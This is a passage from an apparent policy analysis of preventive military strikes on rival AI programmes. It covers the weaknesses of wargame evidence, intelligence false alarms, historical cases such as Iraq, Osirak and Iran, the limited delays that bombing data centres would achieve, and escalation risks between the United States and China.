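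*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) studied another game, Intelligence Rising, which facilitators had run 43 times over four years. It found that races tended to be destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Because the study draws on what experienced facilitators noticed across the games, it is better evidence of which patterns experts found striking than of how often players attack.

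### Why exercises are weak evidence about real decisions

Nobody dies if a player in an exercise makes a bad decision, and a player who recommends bombing a data centre doesn't have to wait to find out whether a nuclear missile is coming back. This could make people more aggressive than they would be in office. It could also make them more cautious, if they are keen to look sensible in front of colleagues and feel little of the fear that a real warning would cause.

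Two hours is also very short. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. After several days of argument, more of them supported a naval blockade, which Kennedy chose. An exercise that ended on the first afternoon would have given a misleading idea of the group's eventual recommendation. An AI crisis might leave leaders with less time than Kennedy had, but an exercise can't show whether it would, because its designers choose the time limit.

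Designers also decide what the crisis is about. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gave players a crisis involving rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic after someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, and in nearly all of them players worried about AI replacing workers too quickly. Those games don't show that officials care more about jobs than about China, because they were designed to be about economic disruption.

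*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers facing criminal misuse of AI. The officials mostly discussed governance and when a government should step in. The scenario did not involve a foreign government on the verge of superintelligence, so it did not test whether they would support a pre-emptive strike.

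The list of options that staff give players also matters. A cyberattack looks moderate if the only other way to stop a rival is an air strike, but extreme if the only alternative is talks. Somebody also has to decide whether each move works. If a facilitator says that the first act of sabotage succeeded and China did nothing, the players will probably be keener to try another.

Exercises also yield few independent results, because players discuss their decisions together. Six runs with 13 people each would involve 78 people, but if each group makes one recommendation, there are only six results. If none of the six groups recommended a strike, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar groups that would do so would still run from zero to about 39%.

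Girven says "the goal is not prediction but preparedness", which is a sensible way to judge the exercises. They can reveal that nobody knows who has authority to act, or that officials need information that no agency collects. Designers could learn more about strikes by running the same crisis many times and changing one thing, such as whether China has offered inspections. If far fewer groups recommended an attack when it had, that would be useful evidence even though the crisis was imaginary.

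### Experts compared with the public

Comparing these results with the small experiment in which 38% of participants, playing the president, authorised a strike on China would not show whether experts were more or less willing to strike than the public. Participants in that experiment decided alone, could only say yes or no, and read that all their advisers wanted an attack. RAND's players advised a president as a group, had a range of options and could argue with one another. RAND also did not count how many of them wanted a strike.

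Their views on cooperation are also hard to compare, because the two groups were asked about different things over very different periods. Participants in that experiment estimated the chance of particular agreements within 100 years. Experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey rated how coherent the world's AI rules would be in 2035, and the median score was 29 out of 100. Both groups were fairly pessimistic.

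A fair comparison would give officials and members of the public the same scenario and the same choices. It should also ask each person separately how likely a war over AI is and whether they would recommend a strike, because some of the people most worried about such a war might be the least willing to start one.

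## How could the threat be misjudged?

A leader who bombs a rival's AI programme to avoid domination has to believe that the rival is close to a breakthrough, that the finished system will work, that it will give the rival a decisive advantage, and that the rival will use this advantage aggressively. If any of these beliefs is false, the strike is a mistake.

Experts disagree widely about how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then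 makes the longest estimate look much too cautious. These specialists disagreed even though they can see the American programmes fairly well, and a president would be asking about a foreign programme, which is harder to observe.

The system might also disappoint its makers. A training run can fail, or produce a model that does well on tests but is too unreliable to trust with anything important. Even if the model works, Mueller expects it to take more than a few years to spread through a major economy and its armed forces.

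A dominant rival would not necessarily attack. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while risking or giving up almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might leave a weaker one alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth, end profitable trade and perhaps expose a few of its cities to surviving nuclear weapons.

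A leader who fears loss of control doesn't need the last two beliefs, but must believe that the system will escape and be powerful enough to do enormous harm. Whether it escapes depends on how well the rival's engineers can control it, which is hard to judge from abroad.

### What outsiders can't see

Satellites can detect large data centres, but they can't show whether developers have found a better algorithm that gets more out of the same chips. Brundage adds that a country may run its models in a data centre abroad, and doubts that outside signals alone will show whether the work is civilian or military.

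In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector can count missiles without learning much else about a country, but finding out what an AI system is for might require seeing the country's military plans and its companies' trade secrets, which are what governments least want to show a rival.

There is also no agreed point at which a programme becomes dangerous. Delaney notes that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not by itself bring supremacy, because the size of the gap matters. Participants at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods,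 or change military outcomes. Those are better questions, but the answer to each is a matter of degree. Even Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" means too little to serve as the threshold for a threat.

Foreign analysts may soon have less evidence of what Chinese AI models can do. Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download and test, but Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that the most powerful ones will not remain freely available. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the leaders of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions. If the companies stop releasing their models, American officials may suspect them of hiding something, even if their only reason is to make more money.

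### The observability problem

MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, requires each side to notice when the other is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that neither side can do this reliably. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

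Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to confirm it, and that the work might be spread across many laboratories. A government that saw signs of a breakthrough would have to attack or wait for better information. Its rival would know this, so each side might attack because it expected the other to. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to pretend to be further behind than it is. Once its rival has caught it doing so, even honest reassurance will be hard to believe.

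Hendrycks and Khoja answer both Arnold and their critics at RAND that the race itself creates the danger, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They expect that without the talks and verification MAIM recommends, the race would be between hidden and heavily protected projects, which would be even harder to judge.

They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't give anyone better information. But bad information does more damage when a government is ready to act on it. A government that only watches a project can correct an overestimate months later, but if it has already attacked, the correction comes too late. A mistaken cyberattack would still do far less harm than a mistaken missile strike. The reply also depends on verification that states have yet to put in place. Arnold points out that MAIM's proposers leave AI-assisted inspection to a far future in which development needs fewer chips and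 is less centralised. He adds that the inspection tools might arrive only after someone has passed the dangerous point.

### A worked example of false alarms

Even fairly good intelligence produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose that 5% of the programmes a government suspects are near a breakthrough, and that its intelligence agencies flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest. For every 1,000 suspected programmes, 50 are near a breakthrough, and the agencies flag 40 of them. They also flag 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged programmes, or about 30%, are near a breakthrough.

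In the earlier illustration of a declining state, striking became the better choice once the chance of a large loss of power passed about 26%. A state that followed that rule would strike a flagged programme, where the chance is 30%, and would be wrong seven times in ten. It would also gain very little on average, since war is worth 3 in that model and waiting is worth about 2.9.

| Suspected programmes that are real | Real ones flagged | Others flagged | Flagged programmes that are real |
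|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |

Catching more of the dangerous programmes barely raises the chance that a flagged programme is dangerous, because most flags come from the far larger group of harmless ones. Reducing false alarms raises that chance much more. The last row is the most worrying for anyone briefing a president, since nobody knows whether the starting figure should be 5% or 1%, and the agencies would sound equally alarmed either way.

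If a second agency with the same accuracy independently flagged the programme, the chance that it was real would rise from 30% to 77%. But if both agencies had relied on the same informant, the second warning would add nothing.

The state in this example has also compared the wrong probability with the 26% threshold. The threshold applies to the chance that power would really shift, but the flag shows only that the programme may be close. Suppose the leader thinks each of the other three beliefs is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 15%, so the state should wait. A flag would justify a strike only if the leader were at least about 88% sure that the other three beliefs were all true.

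### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found some old chemical munitions but no stockpile. The agencies had understood Saddam Hussein's intentions better than his weapons capabilities, since the group also concluded that he had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

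The mistake began with reasonable suspicions. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme had been much more advanced than Western agencies had thought, so analysts were determined not to miss such a programme again. Saddam had also obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

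Some of the evidence about Iraq's weapons was weaker than it looked, and officials overstated it in public. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Iraq had also tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for ordinary rockets, and they were right.

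By the time inspectors returned in November 2002, a search that found nothing could hardly count in Iraq's favour. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would miss them half the time. A fruitless search should reduce the analyst's confidence to about 82%. If the analyst thinks the country hides weapons so well that inspectors would miss them nine times out of ten, confidence falls only to 89%. On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

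The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failure over Iraq, argued that better analysts would have been less certain but would probably not have concluded that Iraq had disarmed. Good analysis might likewise fail to prevent a mistaken strike on an AI programme. A government willing to attack when it thinks the danger is 26% likely would attack whether analysts put the likelihood at 60% or 90%.

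AI leaves even more room for this mistake. Inspectors who search every suspected warehouse and find no chemical shells have some evidence that there are none, but finding no superintelligence in a data centre doesn't show that nobody is about to build one. After invading Iraq, the United States could at least find out that it had been wrong. If it bombed a half-finished training run, it might never learn whether the system would have worked.

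### Is China trying to build AGI?

American officials could also be wrong about what China wants. In the CNAS report that prompted the headlines about bombing, Stokes compares four accounts of Chinese policy and concludes that the best is a messy, still-developing mixture of them. Chan (2026), a specialist in Chinese technology, was more definite and told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal.

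Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". An American who reads it in an official document may see a plan to build a machine as capable as a person, when the phrase was meant to describe software useful in many industries.

Chinese companies often do mean AGI when they use the term. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Z.ai, describing a system that would learn from the results of its own actions, and says Z.ai is far from alone in discussing AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China supports AI in robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If that path worked, analysts who watched only for huge training runs might miss China's progress towards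 AGI.

Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to lead the world in AI, and that powerful AI would let it automate repression. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has an interest in making this argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. But a government can want the best AI industry in the world, and use it to watch its own citizens, without planning to dominate other countries through superintelligence, so Chan's and Anthropic's claims could both be true. The case for a strike would need evidence that the government plans such domination, and a company's ambitions are not enough to show what its government intends.

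### Would a lead become lasting power?

Most arguments for striking first assume that a large lead in AI could be enough to defeat a nuclear power. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it meant enough of an advantage for "complete world domination". That is a very high standard, and the commentary doubts that AI will meet it.

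In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, Fearon, the theorist of commitment problems, argues that even a country with AGI is unlikely to be able to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. A disarming attack would need thousands of steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chances. The rival could make the attack harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. It could also get around a perfect missile defence by smuggling bombs into the attacker's country.

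Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth helps against a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and it would remain so even if AGI made the United States many times richer.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the greatest advantage would come from inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, rather than from any particular weapon, because a rival that countered one would soon face another. Fearon replies, in effect, that inventing weapons is easier than fielding them. Fielding them requires building factories, training soldiers and making thousands of practical decisions, which gives a rival time to respond. Who is right depends largely on whether AI could speed up manufacturing and military organisation as much as research. So far there is much better evidence that it can speed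 up research.

Fearon accepts that better targeting could make nuclear powers more nervous in a crisis, and that a country slow to respond to new technology could lose conventional battles or disputed territory. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. His chapter is therefore a strong argument against striking AI programmes for fear of domination, but it does little to address the fear of losing control of AI.

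Fearon's argument may also fail to reassure Chinese leaders. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If its leaders came to believe this, they might attack even if Fearon was right.

### Missing a real threat

Governments have also been too slow to recognise real dangers. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Delaney sees a similar risk for China, where influential people seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American success could surprise them.

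Demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but it also means missing more real threats. Suppose the agencies in the worked example adopt a stricter standard that flags only 2% of harmless programmes and half of the dangerous ones. A flagged programme is then dangerous about 57% of the time, up from 30%, but the agencies miss 25 of the 50 dangerous programmes, up from 10.

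How strict the standard of evidence should be depends on how much harm a missed threat would do. Arnold describes that harm as existential, which would justify many false alarms if they led only to more spying, but perhaps not if they led to war between nuclear powers. If Fearon is right, a country could survive being second to AGI. Governments can also reduce the harm in advance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, whatever course AGI takes. A president who expected the country to cope with a missed threat could more safely wait for better evidence.

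### Evidence that would reduce both errors

Better information can reduce false alarms without missing more real threats. Stokes wants the American government to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Tracking both should help because a stockpile of chips or a laboratory breakthrough is ambiguous on its own. Arnold would also track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, along with the movements of talented researchers and energy supply.

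Brundage proposes accounting for how computing power is used. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so it should be possible to learn where most of them are. Each chip can do only so many calculations per second, so a country that could show how it had used nearly all of its chips would have little computing power left for a secret project. Special hardware might confirm some of this without revealing what a company was working on. This accounting would be much easier under an inspection agreement, but even without one, states could tell each other before releasing a major model or invite foreign researchers to visit.

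Governments could take some easier precautions, based on the mistakes made over Iraq. Analysts could trace every report to its original source, so that five reports from one defector didn't count as five pieces of evidence. Specialists who disagreed could explain why to the president in person, instead of in a footnote. And before anyone proposed a strike, officials could write down what evidence they would expect to see if the rival were not close to a breakthrough, to check that new intelligence could change their minds.

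## What would a strike achieve, and how could it escalate?

Even if a government is right that its rival is about to build a dangerous AI system, bombing the rival's data centres could be a mistake. The rival might recover within a year or two, and the war that followed might do more harm than the system would have done.

No country is known to have bombed a data centre to stop another from developing advanced AI. The evidence therefore comes from a computer model, attacks on nuclear programmes, and Iran's attacks on commercial data centres, which had other aims.

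### How long would a strike delay a rival?

One researcher has modelled how much the United States or China could delay the other's AI development by destroying its computing power. The model starts with an AI system that the attacker wants to delay, such as a superintelligence or an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and an estimate of the computing power needed to train it. The researcher combined this with a forecast of the world's supply of AI chips, data from Epoch AI on how those chips are distributed among countries, and an estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. The delay is how much later the rival would build the system after an attack than without one.

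The researcher varied how much computing power the attacker destroyed, whether the attack also disrupted the supply of new chips, whether the attacks continued, and whether the victim pooled its remaining computing power. Extensive attacks delayed a rival by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years.

A single attack on existing computing power would achieve surprisingly little, even if it destroyed 90% of the total, because the supply is growing so fast. In an invented example, a country has 100 units of computing power and is on course to double its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the 100 new units due that year still arrive, so the country ends the year with 110 units, more than it had before the attack.

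| Time after the attack | Total without an attack | Total after the attack | How far behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 40 months |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The country never gets the 90 units back, but after three years they are a small part of what it would have had without the attack. It has also lost the research it would have done in the meantime, so its AI would be further behind than its computing power. In the model, attacks that also cut off new chips had a longer effect, and continuous attacks had the longest because they prevented rebuilding.

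The victim can also devote more of its surviving chips to AI research. Before an attack, many companies share a country's chips and use a lot of them to serve customers. Afterwards, the government might take over the chips and give them to its best laboratory. The researcher assumed that the laboratory would get 90% of the surviving computing power and 90% of any built later, and would use it all for AI research. Under that assumption, the reallocation nearly cancelled the effect of an attack on both data centres and chip supply.

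A weaker attack could even help the project that prompted it. Suppose the rival's best laboratory had 25% of the country's computing power, and the attack destroyed 70% of the total. If the government then gave the laboratory 90% of what remained, the laboratory would have 27% of the original total, slightly more than before, though the rest of the economy would suffer badly.

### What could change the estimate?

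In the model, the victim keeps building at the planned rate. But private investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure data centres that an enemy had just shown it could destroy. Construction would slow, and the delay would be longer than in the model, unless the government paid instead.

The results also depend on how much AI progress comes from better algorithms. An attack destroys chips, but the rival's researchers keep what they have learned and can run more experiments on the surviving machines. The researcher assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, so algorithms would improve very fast near the end. If progress depended more on computing power, destroying chips would set the rival back further. If someone found a way to train powerful systems with few chips, the attack might hardly matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection to deterrence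 by sabotage, since some advances don't depend on large clusters of chips in known places.

The model starts with China holding about 14% of the world's AI computing power and assumes that this share will fall to 9% by the time of an attack, as the United States closes off legal chip imports, smuggling and the use of chips abroad. China would recover faster if it made many more of its own chips.

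Perhaps the most generous assumption is that the attack works. The researcher chose how much computing power each attack destroyed, without estimating how likely an attacker was to destroy that much. The researcher expects that a delay of several years would require successful attacks on dozens of sites, many of them in the home territory of a nuclear power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, puts the number in the hundreds and argues that neither superpower could hit that many without nuclear weapons. Attacks on either scale would be much larger than the limited raid that a leader might find acceptable.

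The researcher considers an American attack on China enormously difficult and a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible, because China would have more sites to hit and is less able to fight far from home. China also relies on foreign chips, so disrupting America's chip supply would damage its own. If the United States then retaliated against Chinese data centres, China could end up further behind than before.

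A delay is useful only if someone uses the time well. A government that fears domination could use two years to catch up, or to make its nuclear forces harder to disable. If it fears loss of control instead, it needs engineers in both countries to spend that time on safety, which engineers in the country it bombed are unlikely to do. They would probably be working in a protected military site, in greater secrecy, under orders to finish before the next attack. A delay of the same length would be much more useful if it came from an agreement.

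### Should a state strike early or wait?

The researcher found that attacks on a rival's chip supply cause the most delay if they come early, before the rival has installed the chips it needs. But at that stage there is little evidence that the rival's AI will ever be dangerous. By the time the rival has built systems that would convince a sceptical president of the danger, an attack would cause much less delay.

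Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early strike would delay a dangerous programme by four years, but the government is only 20% sure that the programme is dangerous. If it waited until it was 70% sure, a strike would gain only one year. Weighted by these probabilities, the early strike gains 0.8 years and the late one 0.7, so they look about equally good. But four out of five early strikes would hit a country whose programme was not dangerous, compared with three out of ten late ones.

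Another risk of waiting is that, as Mazarr points out, a state may be able to prevent an attack once it reaches superintelligence. A government that waits for certainty could therefore get it only when a strike would no longer work.

Mazarr doubts, though, that such a moment will come. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and new discoveries to take years to become useful products or weapons. If that is right, leaders will feel less pressure to attack, because no single advance will threaten to make them helpless. They would also find it very hard to choose when to strike, since each step would look much like the one before. An intelligence explosion lasting a few weeks would put more pressure on them to attack, but would leave hardly any time to organise strikes on dozens of sites.

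### What happened after Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria?

People who think strikes work often point to Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israel destroyed in 1981. Iraq still had no nuclear weapons in 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors began to dismantle its programme.

But Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources to show that the raid had mixed effects. It deprived Iraq of a reactor that might have made plutonium for bombs, so Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder and slower. It also prompted Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme was badly run, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

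In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter also doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and foreign inspectors or technicians would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried. The raid may also have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, is much more favourable. It credits Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor near Deir ez-Zor with delaying both countries' nuclear programmes for far longer than rebuilding would have taken. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, and by 2011 it was in a civil war. INSS also warns that Israel's enemies have learned from these attacks and made later targets harder to hit.

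The disagreement is partly about what would have happened without the raid. If Saddam was going to use Osirak to build a bomb, the raid may have delayed him by several years, but if he had no weapons programme in 1981, it helped to create one. Neither bombing should get credit for later events that Israel couldn't have counted on when it sent its aircraft. The Gulf War stopped Iraq's programme, and Syria's civil war made it very unlikely that Syria would start again.

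The Osirak raid is an uncomfortable precedent for an attack on China. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, bombing its data centres might turn a general interest in the technology into a secret national project, as the raid did in Iraq. This objection would be much weaker if China were already racing as fast as it could, because an attack could hardly make it more determined.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that air strikes don't reliably produce the results their supporters expect. They may stop a programme for a while, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Countries with advanced programmes are the most likely to respond in ways that make the problem worse, and the United States and China have the most advanced AI programmes.

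### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22, using heavy bombs designed to reach underground targets. The fighting lasted 12 days. An early American intelligence assessment suggested the attacks had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years.

The biggest unknown is what has happened to the uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. With further enrichment, this would be enough for about ten bombs. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency reported in September that it couldn't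 establish the stockpile's current size, form or location.

Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, about eight months after the ceasefire that followed the first attacks. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were hit in the new war too.

By November, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In the previous quarter, inspectors had worked only at Bushehr, a nuclear power plant the attacks had not damaged. Iran blamed security concerns and an American offer to pay for information about its nuclear work, according to *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*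 (EconoTimes, 2026). The IAEA also knows of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, but *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (The National, 2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The attacks did a lot of damage, and Iran is not known to have built a bomb since, so they have not clearly failed. But outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the bombing. The attackers can't be sure how much time they gained, and they may find it harder to notice if Iran decides to build a weapon.

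The same problem would probably be worse with AI. Iran's uranium is heavy and radioactive, and inspectors could measure it if Iran let them in. A laboratory can keep copies of a trained AI model in several places. Satellite photographs of a bombed data centre wouldn't show whether the model had survived, or whether engineers had resumed training it somewhere else. Foreign researchers or inspectors who might have found out would presumably have left the country.

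In an article about whether to attack Iran, written years before either war, Braut-Hegghammer argued that an attacker that has gained time by bombing a country can then bomb it again, contain it or overthrow its government. In Iraq between 1991 and 2003, further air strikes achieved little, containment broke down and regime change was a disaster. Regime change in China or the United States would be unthinkable, and neither country would be easy to contain. An attacker that wanted a lasting result would therefore have to keep bombing a nuclear power or persuade it to sign an agreement.

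### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. This was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud computing companies. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes it as part of a barrage of drones and missiles that Iran fired at Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

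Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power. Amazon divides its Emirati data centres into three zones so customers can keep working if one fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack knocked out two of the three, and basic services such as storage, databases and rented computing power failed. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists disruptions to banks, payment systems, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) says Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted on March 11.

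Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. It said it attacked the Bahrain site because the American military used it. The military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, and did not disclose whether the attack had affected its systems. The United States was already bombing Iran, so any military response to the attack on Amazon is hard to separate from the rest of the war. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that companies were still investing in very large data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

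The attack shows how quickly damage to a data centre can spread to people who have nothing to do with AI research. It is much weaker evidence of whether bombing can hold back a rival's AI. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and disrupting banks and frightening investors for a few days was enough for that purpose. An attacker trying to stop superintelligence would need to set its rival back by years. Amazon's customers could move their work to other countries, and the company's main data centres in the United States were untouched.

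Iran also hit buildings in two small countries without nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be in their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. American data centres abroad would be much easier for China to reach than those in Indiana or Wisconsin, so the Gulf attack is better evidence of how a state might retaliate after a strike on its own AI programme.

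### How would a rival behave if it expected a strike?

A government that expects an attack on its data centres will respond, for example by hiding its progress, spreading the work across more sites, trying to finish sooner, or attacking first. Each of these would make the other side more nervous.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, so that the United States can't predict what China will do and has less reason to start a fight before China is ready. This could backfire, because an American president who knows that China is hiding something may assume the worst, as analysts did with Iraq.

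Dispersal has drawbacks too. CSIS expects China to gather its chips into huge clusters, because its best laboratory would otherwise have too few to keep up. Katzke and Futerman point out that a government trying to protect a project from spies is likely to centralise it, which makes it more vulnerable to a single military attack. A country that feared bombing more than theft would spread its project out and accept some loss of speed and secrecy. Dispersed and protected projects would be less tempting targets, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left to deter anyone, which would be dangerously unstable.

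A government threatened with a strike might speed up its AI programme, which is probably the worst response for everyone else. If it expects an attack within months, it has a reason to cut safety tests, because testing leaves more time for the attack to come first. A threat meant to prevent a loss of control over AI could therefore make one more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that fear of American dominance could also make other governments increasingly reckless in how they develop and use AI.

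Finally, a government that expects an attack may strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned that such fears could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that moves chips to a protected site and puts its air defences on alert looks much the same whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack, so these early moves are easy to misread.

Secret sabotage adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances. If it discovered the sabotage during a crisis, it might wonder what else the hackers had reached.

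### How could a strike lead to nuclear war?

The escalation steps in MAIM describe what an attacker might do next if sabotage failed. The victim also chooses how to respond, and it may skip several steps.

Suppose the United States bombs a group of Chinese data centres. China's most obvious reply is to attack American ones. If it couldn't easily reach the American mainland with conventional weapons, it might choose American data centres in Asia or the Gulf, or launch cyberattacks on power supplies in the United States. Chinese leaders might consider this proportionate, but Americans without electricity might not, and the United States has not ruled out a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

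China might also attack the bases and ships that had launched the strike. Many American forces in the region are in Japan and South Korea, so an attack on them would bring those two countries into the conflict. Expecting this, American commanders would want to destroy the Chinese missiles that threatened those bases. A president who had ordered a raid on a few buildings would then be asked, possibly before the raid began, to approve a war against China's armed forces.

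An American attack on China's conventional missiles could create pressure to use nuclear weapons. China's missile force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, and one of its main types can carry either kind of warhead, so the attack might destroy nuclear missiles by accident. Even if it didn't, Chinese officers who saw their radars and communications fail would have to guess whether the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons too. China has several hundred nuclear warheads, compared with several thousand for the United States, so its leaders might fear losing them all unless they used them soon.

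China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which is a reason to think it would hold back from using them. But its leaders might decide that even a conventional attack on their nuclear forces had released them from the promise.

AI would make the fear worse. China would have just lost much of its AI programme, while the United States would presumably still have its own. If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence would soon let the United States find and destroy their missiles, waiting to use them would seem even more dangerous than in an ordinary war.

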